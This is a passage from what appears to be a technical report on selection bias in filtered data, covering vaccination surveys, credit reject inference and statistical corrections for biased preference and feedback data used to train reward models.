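Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as a rough imitation of Facebook's weights. This raised the error by 1 point, so that the survey overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points at the time. Recruitment therefore mattered more than weighting. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post, and the organisers gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

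Small surveys could also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. In India, however, a larger survey again did worse than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, with a designed survey of about 2,700. The Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average after weighting, and the designed survey by 14.

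### Why more responses did not help

Bradley and colleagues analysed these errors with an identity that Meng (2018) derived in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

retained average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Across the whole population, ρ is the correlation between a record's value and whether the record was kept (1 if kept, 0 if not), and σ is the standard deviation of the values. The fraction of records kept is f.

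The derivation starts from the retained average, which is the average of (kept × value) divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of kept and value, divided by f. That covariance is their correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of kept, which equals 1 with frequency f, is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term. The derivation requires no assumption about why records went missing, but the recorded values must be correct.

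In the earlier example, a filter kept 80% of 600 verdicts for A and 40% of 400 verdicts for B. The fraction kept overall, f, is 0.64, so the middle term is 0.75. σ is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49, and ρ is 0.41. Multiplying ρ, the middle term and σ gives 0.15, the gap between A's 75% share of the retained verdicts and its true share of 60%.

The Facebook survey had a far smaller ρ and a slightly larger error. Some 250,000 of about 255 million American adults answered in a typical week, so f was about 0.001 and the middle term about 32. An error of 17 points then requires a ρ of only about 0.01. If 80% of adults had answered and ρ had been the same, the error would have been a quarter of a point. So even with 250,000 answers, the error depends on the share of the population that the dataset covers.

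Bradley and colleagues express the error as an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample whose typical error would be as large. Kish's formula, used earlier for unequal weights, measures only lost precision, while this measure also includes bias. When most of the error is bias, the effective sample size is roughly σ² divided by the squared error. For a 17-point error, that is 0.25 / 0.0289, or about 9. The researchers estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. Meng found a similarly large reduction in effective sample size for reported support for Donald Trump before the 2016 election. With a ρ of about −0.005, answers from 2.3 million voters would have been as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400.

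The same arithmetic applies to preference data. In the earlier example, the 640 retained verdicts estimate A's overall share about as well as 11 verdicts drawn at random before filtering. A million verdicts from the same filter would do no better. Even a slight imbalance in the filter makes a large dataset much less informative about A's share than its size suggests. If the filter kept 65% of the verdicts for A and 62.5% of those for B, A's share of the retained verdicts would be 60.9% instead of 60%, and a million of them would estimate A's overall share about as well as 2,700 random ones.

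Meng's identity explains an error after someone has measured it. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because they knew the survey's estimate, the CDC's figure, the sample size and the number of adults. An outsider with a filtered dataset knows only the retained average, and would need f as well as an assumed ρ to correct it. If 70% of retained labels are "harmful" and ρ is 0.1, the true share is about 68% when f is 0.8 but 55% when f is 0.1. A correction based on a limit on the selection ratio R does not require f.

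Even a known ρ applies to only one question. It rose during 2021 in both large surveys, though Bradley and colleagues caution that people's reasons for responding had not necessarily changed. While few people could get the vaccine, eagerness for it had little effect on who was vaccinated. Once most adults were eligible, the same response habits could produce a larger error. As a result, both surveys also exaggerated how fast uptake was growing, and comparing months did not cancel the bias. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the team that ran the Facebook survey, accepts that large surveys do not solve every problem but argues that no single number can summarise a survey's suitability for every purpose. In feedback data, a filter that barely affects judgements of tone could therefore still badly distort judgements of danger.

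### A correction that came close

*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (Andridge, 2023) tested whether a model for data missing not at random (MNAR) could have detected the bias in two surveys. In the Household Pulse survey, between 6.6% and 7.8% of the people invited responded. In the Facebook survey, about 1% of the users who saw an invitation on a typical day responded. Andridge suspected that people who opposed vaccination were less likely to take part in surveys about the pandemic.

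The method is a pattern-mixture model, which needs an assumed difference between the people who answered and the rest. Andridge based that difference on census data. A regression on the respondents' age, gender, education, race and ethnicity first gives each of them a predicted tendency to be vaccinated. The census supplies the same traits for the whole population, so the analyst can calculate how far the respondents' average prediction is from everyone else's. The model then multiplies this gap by

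(φ + (1 − φ)·r) / (φ·r + (1 − φ))

to get the gap in the real tendency to be vaccinated. Both gaps are in standard deviations. r is the correlation between the predicted and real tendencies among respondents, and φ is the analyst's assumption about why people responded. At φ = 0, response depends only on the recorded traits and the multiplier is r. At φ = 1, it depends on the real tendency and the multiplier is 1/r. At φ = 0.5 the multiplier is 1.

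Suppose 70% of respondents are vaccinated and the average prediction for nonrespondents is 0.2 standard deviations lower. If respondents are a tiny part of the population and the spread is the same in both groups, the estimates are as follows.

| Correlation r | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 63% | 39% |

The range widens as the recorded traits become weaker predictors. In the two surveys, r rose from about 0.25 in the first months to just over 0.5 in the spring.

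Andridge averaged over all values of φ and obtained intervals that contained the CDC's figure in every round of both surveys. The surveys' own intervals contained it only twice. With φ = 0.5, the estimate for the Facebook survey was close to the truth in every round, while the estimate for Household Pulse was too low in the early rounds, when the bias was small, and very close in the last two. Other statisticians had recommended 0.5 as a default in 2020, so Andridge did not pick it to fit the CDC's figures.

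This is good evidence that a model with an untestable assumption can beat ordinary weighting, but the model's estimates were imprecise. For vaccine hesitancy, which has no official count to check against, Andridge's intervals averaged about 30 percentage points wide for the Facebook survey and 40 for Household Pulse.

The method can also miss the effect of a rater filter. When r is positive, the multiplier is positive for every φ from 0 to 1, so the recorded traits always determine the direction of the correction. In PluriHarms, filtering raters for consistency would raise the average harm score, but their recorded traits barely predict who is consistent. The gap in predictions would therefore be close to zero, and so would the correction, whatever the value of φ.

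An analyst also can't safely assume that a dataset is biased in the same direction as a similar one. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination figures for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 points, and 24 surveys significantly overestimated uptake. But seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 underestimated it. Adjusting the later surveys upwards based on those early results would have made most of them less accurate.

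### Robust training on a health survey

Household Pulse also measured anxiety and depression, and its rates were implausibly high compared with those from a telephone survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS). Sahoo and colleagues used the two surveys to test the worst-case training method described in the previous section. They trained models on the 2021 Household Pulse data (about 1.12 million responses, with a response rate of 2% to 10%) and tested them on BRFSS data (about 424,000 responses, with a response rate of 44%). The models predicted a score from 0 to 12 for symptoms of anxiety and depression, using 44 features of respondents and the states they lived in.

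Ordinary training gave similar losses on BRFSS whether the model was linear, a neural network or a set of decision trees, so a more flexible model did not remove the bias. With the robust method, the loss fell as Γ, the assumed limit on selection, increased, but rose again beyond a certain point.

The researchers also tried weighting the Household Pulse respondents to match the BRFSS respondents' age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity. The weights slightly improved robust training for a linear model but made little difference for a neural network, as theory predicts for a flexible model. With both models, weighted robust training beat the unconditional method, which uses one limit for the whole dataset, at every value of Γ they tried.

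The robust method's loss on Household Pulse responses held out from training rose as Γ increased. A developer who tested only on such data would conclude that the method was a mistake and choose ordinary training. Some values of Γ were useful, but Sahoo and colleagues could identify them only because they had the BRFSS answers.

BRFSS is also an imperfect standard. More than half of the people contacted did not respond. The 2021 survey did not include the questions behind the 0-to-12 score, so the researchers estimated each person's score from a related question, using a conversion based on 2018 data from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio. Some people may also answer questions about their mental health differently on the phone and online. The robust method may therefore have adjusted partly for a difference in measurement.

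In a second experiment, the researchers created the bias themselves, so they knew how the data was biased. They resampled training data from the records of 19,571 intensive-care patients so that a patient's chance of inclusion depended on length of stay, the outcome to predict. With Γ at values from 2 to 16, the robust method was again less accurate than ordinary training on the biased data but more accurate on the original population. The unconditional method behaved much like ordinary training. This resampling is closer to a filter that deletes preference verdicts based on the verdicts themselves, although length of stay is a number of days and a verdict has only two or three possible values.

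### Loans that lenders refused

Lenders face the same problem each time they update a credit-scoring model, because only accepted applicants have a repayment history. Reject inference methods fill in the missing outcomes. In one common version, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label some of the refused ones as likely to repay or default, and trains again on both groups.

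Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, doubted that such methods were reliable. Accepted applicants' records do not show how refused applicants would have behaved, so these methods can improve a model only with additional information or an assumption that happens to be right. Suppose a loan officer accepts only those self-employed applicants who seem well organised, and nobody records that impression. Of those accepted, 10% default, while 30% of those refused would have defaulted. A model trained on the accepted group predicts 10% for all self-employed applicants. If the lender uses it to label 1,000 of the refused applicants, it adds about 100 defaults to the data instead of 300. A model trained on the enlarged dataset then repeats the error, with more records appearing to support it. A reward model that relabels discarded comparisons can reinforce its own errors in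 the same way.

Crook and Banasik (2004) tested the idea in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* They had data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could treat the riskier applicants as refused, train a model on the rest, and check its predictions against all the applicants' actual outcomes. Even when they treated a large share as refused, a model trained on everyone was only modestly better than one trained on the accepted group. Neither reweighting nor filling in the missing outcomes captured much of that gain.

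One likely reason is that lenders base most decisions on information in the application. When they use nothing else, a flexible model fitted to accepted applicants is already correct for every kind of applicant the lender sometimes accepts. The remaining risk is for applicants below the cut-off, where the model has to extrapolate.

A few lenders have collected the missing outcomes by granting loans they would normally refuse. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that offered small consumer loans. The company had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and these borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of accepted applicants. If the company normally accepted half of its applicants, those it refused would have defaulted 2.4 times as often as those it accepted. If it accepted a fifth, the ratio would be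 about 1.9. As with Meng's identity, inferring the missing group's outcomes from the overall gap requires knowing f, here the fraction of applicants normally accepted.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) developed a more careful form of reject inference that labels only selected refused applicants. They found that it had modest potential to improve scoring models, and that correcting the models' evaluation for sampling bias was much more promising. This makes sense if accepted applicants are mostly safe borrowers, because testing a model on them reveals little about how it ranks risky ones, and a lender that relies on the test may choose the wrong model. Sahoo and colleagues could have made the same mistake with Household Pulse, where the biased test favoured ordinary training.

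### How far the results carry over to feedback data

A lender usually keeps the applications it refused, and a survey organisation usually knows how many people it invited and can look up the population's age and education. Someone who downloads a filtered preference dataset often has neither the discarded prompts nor a count of them. Andridge's correction, Sahoo and colleagues' weights and reject inference all use the features of the missing people or of the population they belong to, so this user could not apply any of them without a substitute for those features. The user could still do worst-case training without weights, but would have no equivalent of BRFSS for choosing Γ.

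The survey errors are a poor guide to the size of errors in feedback. Filters usually keep a much larger share of records than surveys do, which reduces the middle term in Meng's identity. When f is 0.5, that term is 1, compared with 32 for the Facebook survey. But a filter that acts on the verdicts can create a much higher correlation than a person's decision to skip a survey does. A developer's raters may also be a tiny, unusual part of the public they are meant to represent, in which case the filter's error is added to one like the Facebook survey's.

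The lending results may understate how much accuracy is lost when feedback data are filtered. Reject inference had little to correct in Crook and Banasik's data, perhaps because recorded features explained most refusals. Filters on topic or length also depend on recorded features, but filters on ties or disagreement depend on the verdicts themselves. A developer who deletes disputed comparisons therefore cannot assume that the loss will be as modest as it was for a lender.

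A developer who has saved the discarded prompts and answers can collect the missing verdicts cheaply, whereas Kreditech had to lend money to 1,967 people to learn whether they would repay. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human verdict, judging the same number of randomly chosen discards would cost roughly $2,000 or somewhat more. Kozodoi and colleagues' results suggest using the first of those verdicts to test the reward model rather than to train it.

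## Experiments with corrected reward models

Chatbot users copy some answers, vote on a few and don't react to most. Companies can log these reactions very cheaply, but users are much more likely to react to some answers than to others. A reward model trained on the log therefore has a selection problem similar to the one filtering creates. Two projects from 2026 try to correct for it.

### Learning from answers that users copy

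Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM. It treats each copy as the product of two hidden facts, each either 0 or 1:

copied = satisfied × acted

A user might leave an answer uncopied because they disliked it, or because they liked it but had no reason to copy it. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's factual answers and 60% with its casual conversation. Satisfied users copy 80% of the factual answers but only 10% of the conversational ones, and dissatisfied users copy nothing, so the copying rates are 48% and 6%. A reward model trained with every uncopied answer labeled as disliked would score factual answers far higher.

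ImplicitRM trains two networks on the text of each prompt and answer. One estimates p, the chance that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates t, the propensity, which is the chance that the user acts. A copied answer must have satisfied the user. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the user was satisfied = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This is 23% for the factual answers and 57% for the conversational ones. The first network then trains on the loss

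−[w·log p + (1 − w)·log(1 − p)]

where w is 1 for a copied answer and the fraction above for an uncopied one. With the right values of p and t, w averages 60% for both kinds of answer, which is correct. The second network has a matching loss, and training recalculates w as the two estimates change.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the values of w are already right. The log determines only the product pt, which is the copying rate. A rate of 48% fits p = 0.6 with t = 0.8 and p = 0.8 with t = 0.6 equally well. If the networks arrive at the second pair, w averages 80%, so training leaves p at 0.8. The result therefore depends on where the networks start and how they generalise from one answer to another.

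The derivation also assumes that, given the text, a user's decision to act does not depend on whether the answer satisfied them. Real users may well act more often when they are satisfied. This does not matter for copies, because dissatisfied users never copy in this model. Only satisfied users' chance of acting affects the log, so t can stand for that chance alone. The assumption would matter for up and down votes, because both groups leave records.

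To test the method, the researchers took three datasets with complete ratings, split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and simulated which answers users would copy. They then compared each model's predictions with the true labels on unaltered test data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
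|---|---|---|---|
| Count uncopied answers as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best rival on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The standard weighting and doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than no correction. Both still counted uncopied answers as disliked, and reweighting does not correct a wrong label. ImplicitRM's advantage over the uncorrected model was larger when users copied fewer of the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when they copied 10% of those answers and about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

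The simulation may have been easier than the problem the method is meant to solve. An appendix gives the chance that a user acts on an answer as 0.5^(1 − y), where y is the true preference. If y is the yes-or-no label, users act on every answer they like and on half of those they dislike. The rate for disliked answers has no effect, because nobody copies them. All the missing copies would then come from a later step, in which the researchers randomly adjusted the number of visible copies. Every liked answer would have had the same chance of being copied, unlike the factual and conversational answers in the example.

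In another experiment, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219 when the researchers froze the propensity network. They conclude that the chance of acting differs between answers. The drop seems to support this, but a frozen network could also do badly because its propensities are too high or too low overall.

The researchers then used the reward models to train two language models for safety. With ImplicitRM, one model's score on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests, rose from 0.838 to 0.926. The AI judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would have scored 1. The test therefore cannot show whether the correction made the model better at choosing which requests to refuse or only made it stricter.

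### When strong opinions produce more votes

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues) studies clicks, copies and upvotes from users who respond mostly to answers they feel strongly about. The method reweights this feedback with propensity scores, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response, and adjusts the loss for mistaken feedback. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, but these are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the weights contributed.

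A propensity score that depends only on the response cannot fully correct this kind of selection. Suppose 1,000 people read the same answer. It mildly pleases 700 of them, of whom 5% vote, and annoys the other 300, of whom 30% vote. The log has 35 votes for the answer and 90 against, so measured approval is 28% instead of 70%. One reader in eight voted, so each vote gets a weight of eight. The weighted totals are 280 votes for and 720 against, which is still 28% approval.

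Weighting would work if the score captured how strongly each reader felt, but the log does not contain the opinions of the 875 people who did not vote. Response-based weights can still help correct for differences between answers, for example if people rarely vote on long ones. Correcting for differences between pleased and annoyed readers would require another tool, such as a shadow variable.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a further problem with feedback from ordinary users, who choose their own questions. Reward models can generalise reliably from such data only under certain assumptions, including overlap (also called positivity) and no hidden confounding. The second assumption means that no unrecorded trait of the users affects both what they ask and which answers they prefer.

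Suppose anxious patients write 80% of the questions about medicines and prefer the reassuring answer 70% of the time. Nurses write the rest and prefer the reassuring answer 20% of the time. Overall, the reassuring answer wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model without information about the users learns to favour reassurance on medical questions. If a hospital then gives the chatbot to its nurses, they will often get reassuring answers when they would prefer the alternative. Weighting can correct the mixture of users only if the log records which users are nurses.

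Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show in case studies that ordinary reward models fail in such conditions and that models designed with these causes in mind perform better. They also recommend targeted interventions in data collection, because no training method removes the limits of purely observational data. In the example, a developer could assign medical questions to patients and nurses at random. Filtering raters afterwards could bring the problem back if it removed more nurses than patients and nobody recorded occupations.

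### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Other methods start with labels that are plentiful but unreliable and use a small number of trusted labels to correct them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, consider marks on single answers. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Then

true share of good answers = (recorded share − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

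If μ is 10%, ν is 20% and 60% of answers are good, 62% of the marks will be good, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60%. CleanRM estimates separate values of μ and ν for each answer, because people make more mistakes on some answers than on others. Pan and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to work out these error rates from unreliable marks alone, so the method also needs a few clean marks.

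Filtering distorts data differently from labeling errors. If a filter keeps verdicts for A twice as often as for B, it turns a 60% preference for A into 75% but leaves preferences of 0% and 100% unchanged. Fixed error rates could leave both extremes unchanged only if the rates were zero. Error rates that vary by answer could have the same effect as the filter, but the clean labels would then have to come from unfiltered data.

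Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine many AI verdicts with a smaller set of human ones. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people judged, which reveals where the two differ. One of their methods, a version of direct preference optimisation, then minimises

average loss on AI-labelled pairs − weighted average of (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human label)

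The second average covers only the pairs that people judged. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 other pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 57% of the time. Subtracting the 15-point difference lowers the estimate from 70% to 55%. Pooling all the verdicts would give 69%, because the AI's verdicts greatly outnumber the human ones.

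The weights are needed when different models wrote the answers in the two datasets. Each weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in a pair, and each ratio compares how likely the two models were to write that answer. The ratios can become very large for long answers. If one model gives every token of a 200-token answer a 5% higher probability than the other does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000. For a pair of such answers, the weight is about 300 million.

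Xia and colleagues also developed a method that does not assume a Bradley-Terry model. They tested both methods on generating text with a chosen sentiment, summarising, and replying to single messages. The results came close to those of a model trained entirely on human labels.

These methods protect against a biased AI judge, as long as the human labels represent the people whose preferences matter. Suppose 60% of people prefer the cautious answer on every question, and the AI judge picks it 65% of the time. The developer has kept only the human verdicts on which three raters agreed, and 77% of those favour caution. If the judge still picks the cautious answer on 65% of the retained pairs, it appears to underrate caution by 12 points. The correction then moves the estimate from 65% to 77%, which increases the error from 5 points to 17.

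Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, protect against a different pair of errors. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of the reference model that wrote the dataset's answers. Like the doubly robust estimator for surveys, theirs works if either the preference model or the estimated reference model is right. Training based on an ordinary reward model depends on the preference model, while direct preference optimisation depends on both its Bradley-Terry assumption and the reference model.

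The reference model's probabilities describe which answers it wrote, not which verdicts the filtering kept. If filtering raised A's share of the verdicts against B from 60% to 75%, the preference model and the correction would both give 75%, because both rely on the retained verdicts.

Filtering the answers causes a subtler problem. Xu and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the two answers in each pair independently. A developer who drops pairs with similar answers breaks that assumption, even if every remaining verdict is honest. When the reference model is unknown, the method estimates it from the answers in the dataset, so the estimate describes only the answers the filter kept.

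Neither Xia and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues designed their methods for undocumented filtering. Their models of the data have no variable for whether a record was kept or discarded.

### Whether weights affect large networks

Even correct weights may have little effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear link to how often the networks classified images as dogs.

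Networks trained with different weights agreed on an average of 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. Changing the weights therefore made no more difference than changing the starting values. Byrd and Lipton found the same fading effect when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences had the same meaning.

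A network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss left on any example, so a weight of 256 makes little difference. Earlier theory had shown that when a simple linear model can separate its data perfectly, the final boundary depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. But deleting examples changes which ones the boundary has to fit, so a filter could have a lasting effect that weighting fails to reverse.

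The effect of weighting on a reward model depends largely on whether the retained verdicts contradict one another. Suppose the data has 480 verdicts for A and 160 for B on the same pair, and verdicts for B get a weight of 2. No network can fit both sets of verdicts, so the loss is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 480 / (480 + 320) = 60%, however long training lasts. But if each of the 640 verdicts concerns a different pair, a large network can memorise all of them. The weights then affect the result mainly through the order in which the network learns the verdicts and the point at which training stops.

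Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence. How much it restored depended on the penalty's size, which is unrelated to how the data was selected. Dropout, another common way to limit memorisation, did not have this effect.

Later work mostly explained the finding or looked for ways around it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed mathematically how weights affect the course of training and performance on new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists other responses, including a substitute for weighting designed for very large networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on artificial data and small photographs, the kind of data used in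 the original work, and reached the same conclusion.

Reward models trained for a short time can still respond strongly to how their training examples are weighted. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) trained them on about 155,000 comparisons from users of Chatbot Arena, and also used a much smaller set of trusted comparisons, called the target. Their method trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each training example's weight would have changed the final loss on the target, adjusts the weights and repeats.

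In one experiment, the target was 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and coding. Weighting reduced the average loss on a separate test set of the same kind from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave every answer a 50% chance of winning would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than chance. Equivalently, the typical probability given to the preferred answer rose from 51.5% to 57.3%.

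Driss and colleagues learned the weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used them to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which improved. They got similar results with a simple formula that calculates a weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers. The formula also helped on comparisons it had not been fitted to.

This is consistent with Byrd and Lipton. Driss and colleagues stopped training early, using 100 held-out comparisons to decide when, and trained the larger models for a single pass, so the weights acted during the period when Byrd and Lipton also found an effect. A developer who wants to correct for a filter should limit training in the same way, or use unfiltered verdicts to check that the weights still have an effect at the end of training.

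One advantage of the method over weights based only on topic is that it can give different weights to two verdicts on similar pairs. With an unfiltered target, it could learn that verdicts for B should count more than verdicts for A, so it might partly correct even a filter that depends on the verdict. Driss and colleagues did not test this. Their main result came from matching general data to a specialised subject, and others came from reducing the influence of bots and unreliable AI labels.

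The researchers compared weighting with filters that keep only the examples most useful for the target. The best filter reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting in the same test. When the filters kept only a small part of the data, they tended to keep comparisons in which people preferred the longer answer, and losses rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the reward models then used length as a shortcut.

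They also tested how best to use a limited set of trusted comparisons. For every total they tried, using 250 to guide the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked better than training on all of them. A developer who has audited a small number of discarded verdicts could split them the same way, but would also need to hold some out for testing.

Choosing a target also means deciding which patterns in the data are errors. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculates a weight for each pair in a public preference dataset to remove a reward model's reliance on superficial features, although those features do predict which answer won in that dataset. As with the length bonus derived earlier, a developer cannot tell from the retained verdicts whether a filter or a real preference produced the pattern, and one who wrongly blames a filter will remove a real preference.

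### Testing a correction without revealing the filter

In all these experiments, the researchers had information that a user of a filtered dataset would lack. ImplicitRM's log included every answer that nobody copied. Xia and colleagues knew which labels came from the AI judge, and Driss and colleagues had a trusted target. No experiment tested whether a team with only the retained records could recover preferences that another team had hidden.

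Research on recommender systems offers part of a design for these experiments. *BPL* (2025) trains models on ratings that users chose to give and tests them on ratings collected in a randomised trial. Models trained in the ordinary way predicted ratings well for items that users were likely to rate and badly for other items. A doubly robust method relied less on the training ratings, but this could make it worse at learning about the items users were likely to rate. Testing on the randomised ratings revealed both effects.

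One team could collect 5,000 new comparisons with three verdicts each, and another 1,000 with ten verdicts each for testing. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per verdict, the 25,000 verdicts would cost at least $25,000. The comparisons would have to be new, because a team working with a public dataset might recognise it and look up the missing records.

The first team would make several filtered versions of the 5,000 comparisons. One filter might remove a topic, another verdicts for one kind of answer, and a third every pair on which raters disagreed. At least one version should lose records purely at random, to show how much damage a correction does when none is needed. A second team would receive the retained records but not the filtering rules or the retained fraction f.

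The second team would predict the split of votes on each test pair and give a range for the overall preference in the unfiltered data. Scoring the predicted splits as well as the predicted winners would reveal exaggerated preferences. The first team could then release f, the filtering rule, and the features of the discarded data one at a time, and ask for new predictions after each release. The improvement after each release would measure how much that piece of documentation helps.
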